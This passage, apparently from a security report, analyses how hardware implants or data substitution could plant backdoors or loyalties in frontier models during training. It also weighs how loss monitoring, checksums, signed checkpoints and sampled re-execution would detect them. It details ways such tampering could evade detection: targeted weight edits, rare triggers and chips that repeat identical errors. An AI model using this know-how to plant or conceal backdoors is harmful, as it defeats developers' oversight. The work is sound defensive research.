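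A model can know how a disloyal agent behaves without being disposed to behave like one, and post-training strongly reinforces a helpful and honest character. Hu and colleagues leave open whether behaviours more complex than a memorised string can last as well as theirs did. Until someone tests this, the evidence supports a durable simple backdoor much better than a durable broad loyalty, and it provides almost no information about planting either with hardware.

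### The risk of planting a behaviour blind

An implant's makers get one attempt, and even a good method gives uneven results. Hu and colleagues' largest models averaged 10.5% with the rare string over three runs that differed only in their random seeds. One run reached 20%, so the other two must have averaged less than 6%.

If an attacker plants too little, post-training may erase the behaviour, but planting just enough can be worse for the attacker because the behaviour can also appear without its trigger. Lamerton and Roger's simple backdoor made a model declare its love for a politician. When the backdoor had only just become reliable, the model also did this on up to 21% of prompts that didn't contain the trigger, which any tester would notice. The rate fell to 1% only after about 16,000 examples.

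A planted loyalty can also extend to the wrong people, and an attacker who fails to prevent this could end up helping a rival. When Lamerton and Roger left out the examples of refusal, the model acted loyally in 19% of conversations about other politicians, mostly ones who resembled the intended one. They think the true figure is closer to 13%, because the model judging the conversations made mistakes.

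The attacker also takes a risk by testing the backdoor on the released model. If the backdoor works 8% of the time, the attacker needs about 36 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once, and each try leaves a copy of the trigger in the developer's logs.

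## What monitoring and repeated computation would show

If testers miss a planted behaviour in the finished model, the developer could still detect the tampering in the training run. A developer who kept the run's inputs and had enough trustworthy chips could repeat the calculation and check whether the result was the same. That would double the cost, so developers mostly watch for symptoms and recheck small parts. Engineers developed nearly all of these methods to find worn-out chips. The published detection rates are for accidental or random errors, and deliberate ones could be harder to find.

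### Watching the loss and the gradients

Developers already record the loss, so watching it for spikes adds almost no work, but it catches little besides large errors. Xia and colleagues tried several monitors on the billion-weight model they had corrupted at nearly every step. With ten wrong values per injection, a rule that reacts to loss spikes left the final loss 0.0172 above the clean run's, the same gap as with no protection. With 100,000 wrong values, the rule kept the run from diverging but left a gap of 0.115.

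To test how well the loss reveals corruption, Zheng and colleagues changed 10% of the values in a model's calculations by either 1% or 10%. At first the loss differed by less than 5% from that of an unaltered run, and the difference became harder to see as training continued. On GPUs with real defects, wrong values appeared in the intermediate results well before the loss changed. An engineer who sees a suspicious loss curve therefore can't tell from it which earlier steps were correct.

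A smoother loss curve doesn't always mean a better-trained model. ATTNChecker, which Liang and colleagues published in 2025, finds and corrects extreme values in attention, the part of a model that relates the tokens of a text to one another. In Xia and colleagues' test with ten wrong values, it cut the largest gap in loss between the corrupted and clean runs from 0.123 to 0.037, but the corrupted run still finished with a loss 0.0175 higher. This was a hard test because they also corrupted parts of the model that ATTNChecker doesn't protect.

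Comparing machines with one another is more sensitive than watching one overall number. Part of Xia and colleagues' own method measures how much each machine's values grow as they pass through a layer, and compares that with the median of the other machines. On the billion-weight model, the most sensitive setting caught all 48 test corruptions that had ten wrong values, but it also raised an alarm in 33 of 200 clean steps. The setting Xia and colleagues chose caught only 17 of the 48 but raised no alarms in the clean steps. Every alarm makes the system repeat a step, so the most sensitive setting would repeat about one clean step in six. That is too much repetition for finding worn-out chips, whose small errors mostly do little harm, but a developer who feared small deliberate errors might accept it.

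### Would tampering with the weights show in the loss?

Banerjee and Aarne rank direct tampering with the weights below data poisoning, and they support this with two examples of changes developers would notice. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero, and the zeros are easy to count. Adding random noise to the weights makes the loss jump. Developers regularly save checkpoints and record the validation loss, which is the loss on text held back from training, so they would see the jump between checkpoints.

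Both examples damage the model indiscriminately. If training has levelled out the slope of the loss, changing the weights by $\delta$ raises the loss by roughly

$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac12\sum_i h_i\,\delta_i^2$$

where $\delta_i$ is the part of the change that lies along direction $i$, and $h_i$ is how sharply the loss curves upwards in that direction. Random noise spreads over every direction, including the steepest, so the rise depends on the average curvature. A targeted change can lie mostly in directions where the loss is nearly flat. If the curvature there is a thousandth of the average, the targeted change can be about 32 times as long as the noise before it raises the loss by the same amount.

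A backdoor with a rare trigger is harder still to see this way. Suppose it affects one validation token in ten million and raises the loss on that token by 10. The average loss then rises by

$$10^{-7}\times 10 = 10^{-6}$$

Xia and colleagues found that repeated clean runs of one small model finished with losses up to 0.00046 apart, more than 400 times as much.

Experiments with targeted changes have had mixed results. Ersoy and colleagues added a backdoor directly to a model's weights during fine-tuning, and the loss barely changed. When Tol and colleagues planted one in a large image classifier by flipping bits, its accuracy dropped by about seven percentage points, which any developer would notice. So the argument from detectability holds for pruning and noise, but not necessarily for a small, targeted change. Banerjee and Aarne's ranking may still be right for hardware, but for a different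 reason. An implant's makers would struggle to know which small change to make. If an attacker might have had access to the weights, though, a smooth loss curve doesn't rule out a backdoor.

Banerjee and Aarne worry about model swaps, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and substitutes it for the real one. They recommend signing checkpoints and verifying their origin at every stage of development. A computer signs a checkpoint by calculating the file's hash and combining it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the file hasn't changed since it was signed.

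Signing each checkpoint and verifying the signature would expose an edited or substituted checkpoint, however small the edit. It would not expose an error in the training steps that produced the checkpoint, because the wrong weights would then carry a valid signature. The signing computer also has to receive the true file, and the key has to be kept out of the compromised component's reach.

### Testing individual machines

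A developer can test each machine before a run starts or take it out of service for testing later, but these tests can miss even accidental faults. Lei and colleagues ran the vendor's diagnostic tests for hours on eight machines known to have corrupted training, and the tests detected only two. This was an unusually difficult sample, because all eight had passed an earlier round of stress tests. ByteDance had elsewhere reported that such tests find about 70% of faulty GPUs.

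One reason is that many faults appear only now and then. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on a defective GPU, and only one run went wrong. Other faults depend on the particular numbers in the calculation. Zheng and colleagues report that only a quarter of the faults in their study showed up in tests before deployment, while 40% appeared about a year afterwards. After Lei and colleagues restarted a GPU that had failed a memory test, it passed every test they had, but the fault came back a month later.

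Hardware health readings didn't help identify defective GPUs either. Zheng and colleagues found no useful difference between defective and healthy GPUs in error counters, clock speeds or temperatures.

An implant would be harder to detect by testing than a worn circuit, because its makers could design it to stay inactive in ordinary conditions, as some of the hidden circuits in inference chips do. Passing a test would then show only that the chip calculated correctly during the test.

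### Checking calculations during the run

The alternative is to check the real calculations as they happen. Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication, which combines two tables of numbers into a third, and there is a shortcut for checking it. Take

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The rows of the answer add up to 41 and 93. A much shorter calculation gives the same totals. Adding up the rows of the second table gives 11 and 15, and multiplying the first table by those sums gives $1\times11+2\times15=41$ and $3\times11+4\times15=93$. If the chip had returned 23 instead of 22, the first row would add up to 42 instead of 41, revealing the error.

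Multiplying two tables with $n$ rows and $n$ columns takes about $2n^3$ operations, and the check takes about $4n^2$. With $n=8{,}192$, the check adds only 0.02% to the arithmetic, though moving the numbers adds a larger overhead.

*Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) traces the method to a 1984 paper by Huang and Abraham and identifies rounding as its main difficulty. Because chips round their results, the two totals differ slightly even on healthy hardware, so the check has to tolerate small differences. When Lei and colleagues added up the final 16-bit results, errors had to be about 10,000 times larger for the check to work as well as it did with the more precise 32-bit totals that the GPU keeps while it calculates. Every confirmed detection by checksum in their deployment used the 32-bit totals.

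Their system, AEGIS, also checks part of the forward pass that GPUs often compute twice. To save memory, training software discards intermediate results and recalculates them when the backward pass needs them. AEGIS makes a short fingerprint of the results each time and compares the two. If the software always performs the operations in the same order, the fingerprints should match exactly, so the check doesn't have to allow for small differences. This check found 12 of the 18 incidents that AEGIS detected. In one case, a single bit of a stored number had changed between the two passes, and the memory's error correction had not detected the change.

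In production, AEGIS applied the checksums to only a sample of calculations, which kept the training slowdown to 0.86%. When it checked every matrix multiplication, training slowed by an average of 2.35% in tests on up to 1,024 GPUs.

*SpareTrain*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, goes further and executes every operation twice. It reuses the recalculation that training already does and fits the remaining repeats into moments when a GPU would otherwise be idle. On up to 32 GPUs, this slowed training by 3% to 14%. If the slowdown were as small on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, a developer could duplicate every operation in a frontier run for far less than a second run would cost.

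However, methods that catch accidental faults may miss an implant. Xia and colleagues, who also repeat some calculations, assume that a temporary fault won't affect both attempts identically. That is reasonable for a worn circuit, but a malicious chip could make the same error every time it received the same numbers, so the two wrong answers would match. Checksums are less vulnerable to this because they calculate the total in a different way, but the chip that made the error may also do that calculation.

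None of these checks would detect substituted text. Chips that receive a poisoned document calculate its gradient correctly, so the checksums match and repeating the computation on that document gives the same result. To find the substitution, someone has to compare the text the chips received with the original.

### Re-execution, step by step

Re-execution repeats part of the run on other machines, starting from recorded inputs. In outline, a developer would proceed like this:

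1. During the run, the cluster saves checkpoints and a record of everything else that affects the result: the text in each batch, the random seeds, the software version and the layout of the model across the chips.
2. The developer stores hashes of the checkpoints and the record where the training machines can't alter them.
3. Once the cluster has finished a stretch of the run, someone picks segments of it at random. Nothing inside the cluster can know in advance which ones.
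4. Independent machines load the checkpoint from the start of a chosen segment and run the same steps on the same text, taken from a separate copy of the dataset.
5. The developer compares the hash of the resulting weights and optimiser state with the hash of the next checkpoint.

If the hashes differ, the developer can repeat the segment with more frequent comparisons to find the first step and the first calculation that differ. Each segment also has to start from the checkpoint that ended the previous one. Otherwise an attacker could edit the weights between segments, and both segments would still pass.

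The hashes match only if the two calculations agree in every bit. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because rounded totals depend on the order of addition, and that order can depend on which part of a chip finishes first or on how the network routes the data.

Zheng and colleagues made training repeatable at ByteDance by fixing the order of computations and rewriting some of the software. Repeatable training can still use random numbers, as long as the software generates the same ones each time. The change cut the time engineers spent on debugging by 70% and affected the time per step by less than 0.01%, so speed is not a good reason to avoid repeatable training.

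Repeating a segment on a smaller cluster is harder. When Zheng and colleagues ran a job on 128 GPUs instead of 64, the loss changed more than when they kept 64 GPUs and included a faulty one, because the software divided the work differently. Independent machines would have to reproduce the original division of work and order of addition, even if each machine did the work of many.

Developers already use limited forms of repeated computation. Lei and colleagues say that Google used numerical analysis and reruns to identify suspected corruption when training Gemini 2.5. At ByteDance, Zheng and colleagues' system responds to signs of a problem by dividing the cluster into two halves, feeding both the same text, and comparing hashes of the numbers that pass between stages of the model. The check adds about 3% to the running time while it is active, and the system had handled 40 incidents when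 they wrote. Both companies run these checks when they suspect a problem, but detecting an implant that causes no symptoms would require rerunning segments chosen at random.

### How many steps to repeat

Suppose the developer checks each step independently with probability $p$, and an implant altered $k$ of them. The chance of checking at least one altered step is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The run in the earlier example had two million steps of five seconds each. The last two rows of the table use earlier estimates: 250 poisoned documents, inserted one per step, and the roughly 3,000 strong errors it might take to set the run back by 5%.

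| Altered steps | 0.1% checked (2.8 hours of the cluster's time) | 1% checked (28 hours) | 10% checked (12 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 250 | 22% | 92% | Over 99.99% |
| 3,000 | 95% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

Checking 1% of the steps therefore looks like an efficient defense against any attack that needs hundreds of separate interventions. A separate cluster a hundredth of the size could keep up with the run without interrupting it. But a single edit to the weights would go undetected 99 times in 100, which is another reason to sign checkpoints as well.

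The formula also holds only if the altered steps are scattered. With a checkpoint every hour, the developer would repeat segments of 720 steps. If all 250 alterations fell within one segment, the chance of picking it would be 1%, not 92%.

A developer could in principle check much smaller pieces, such as one chip's share of one step. The run contains $6\times10^{11}$ such shares. An implant that biased one chip's gradients at every step would alter two million of them, so checking just one share in a million would catch it with probability

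$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{2{,}000{,}000}\approx 86\%$$

Repeating the sampled computation would take one chip about 35 days. Saving the inputs would be more of a burden, because the developer would need the numbers that each sampled chip had received from others. This sampling is suited to detecting a constant bias, which has to act all the time to accumulate. It would have only a 0.025% chance of finding even one of 250 substituted documents.

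### When the repeat contains the same flaw

These figures all assume that checking an altered step exposes the alteration. If a check exposes it only with probability $c$, the formula becomes $1-(1-pc)^k$, and when $c$ is zero, repeating the whole run would find nothing. The makers of fast16 seem to have understood this, since the malware could spread to other machines where engineers might repeat a calculation.

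How much a repeated computation can reveal depends on what it shares with the original. The table assumes that altered chips always make the same error when given the same numbers.

| Where the repeat runs | Exposes one altered chip? | Exposes an altered shipment? | Exposes an altered design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same chip | No | No | No |
| Another chip from the same shipment | Yes | No | No |
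| A chip of the same design, bought and shipped separately | Yes | Yes | No |
| A chip of a different design | Only errors larger than the rounding differences | Only errors larger than the rounding differences | Only errors larger than the rounding differences |

Chips from another designer, in the last row, are the least likely to share a flaw, but they also round differently, so their results won't match bit for bit even without tampering. The developer therefore has to allow some difference, which could hide a small bias. The problem gets worse over a long segment because training amplifies tiny differences in the weights.

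A developer could get around this by comparing very small pieces of work. Software on ordinary processors could imitate the original chip's arithmetic, provided the vendor had documented exactly how the chip rounds. Multiplying two 8,192-by-8,192 matrices takes about $1.1\times10^{12}$ operations. At a billion imitated operations per second, that would take 18 minutes, compared with about a millisecond on a training chip. The developer could therefore check only a tiny fraction of a run, but that might be enough to detect a flaw that acted constantly in every chip.

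The repeat must also read unaltered data. If an implant replaces text on its way to the training chips, a repeat that reads the text from a separate copy will give a different result. If the text was replaced before the copy was made, both calculations will use the poisoned text and agree. The developer therefore needs a hash of the text, taken as soon as it passes the filters, to check the copy against. Re-execution can't detect text that was poisoned before it reached the filters, so the filters must catch it.

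An implant can stay inactive to pass a machine test, but this doesn't help it during re-execution. If it altered the original step and stays inactive during the repeat, the results differ. To avoid detection, it has to alter both the original step and the repeat in exactly the same way.

### What a mismatch would tell the developer

By the earlier estimate, a frontier run could have hundreds of accidental incidents, so engineers who found a mismatch would probably blame a worn-out chip. They might still be able to protect the model without learning of the attack, because the remedy in either case is to remove the chip and go back to a checkpoint from before the first error.

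Lei and colleagues traced one fault by mapping the wrong values in a table of results. The errors recurred at regular intervals, and all of them came from one small unit on the chip, which failed only when it carried out one type of instruction. A regular pattern therefore does not prove malice. Nor does an error that recurs on every attempt, because Zheng and colleagues found that some worn-out GPUs do this too. It would be much stranger if several chips made the same mistake on the same input. That would suggest at least a design flaw, and a developer who discarded each faulty chip without comparing it with the others would miss the shared error.

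### What the security standards ask for

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires an air gap and data screening. Neither would keep out a chip altered in the factory or reveal that the chip was calculating the wrong gradient.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft on AI data centres in July, with comments open until late September. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) covers access, management, computation and storage. It lists threats to the firmware that starts a machine and to the small controller that administrators use to manage it remotely, both plausible places for tampering. It leaves the supply chain, the building, its power and cooling, and the staff to a related initiative, so a developer would need other guidance on how to establish where a chip had been before it arrived.

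In August, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposed a design that addresses hardware more directly. It calls for strict partitions between parts of the system, links that carry data in only one direction, and purpose-built components with as few features as possible. For the most critical components, engineers would use formal methods, which prove mathematically that a design meets its specification. This could help with a flaw shared by every chip, which comparing chips with one another wouldn't reveal. But a proof about the design wouldn't show that the factory had followed it.

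RAND intends these facilities for running trained models, and accepts that their software would be fixed and their outside connections very limited. Training would be harder to do in such a facility because developers keep changing the software. The design also aims to keep the weights from being altered after they arrive, so it would preserve any backdoor that an implant had already planted during training.

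Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US government organise exercises in which intelligence agencies test developers' infrastructure and private security companies try to poison frontier models. Such an exercise could also measure how well process monitoring detects deliberate errors. One team would use software to introduce small, consistent errors into a few machines of a test cluster, and another would try to find them without knowing how many there were.
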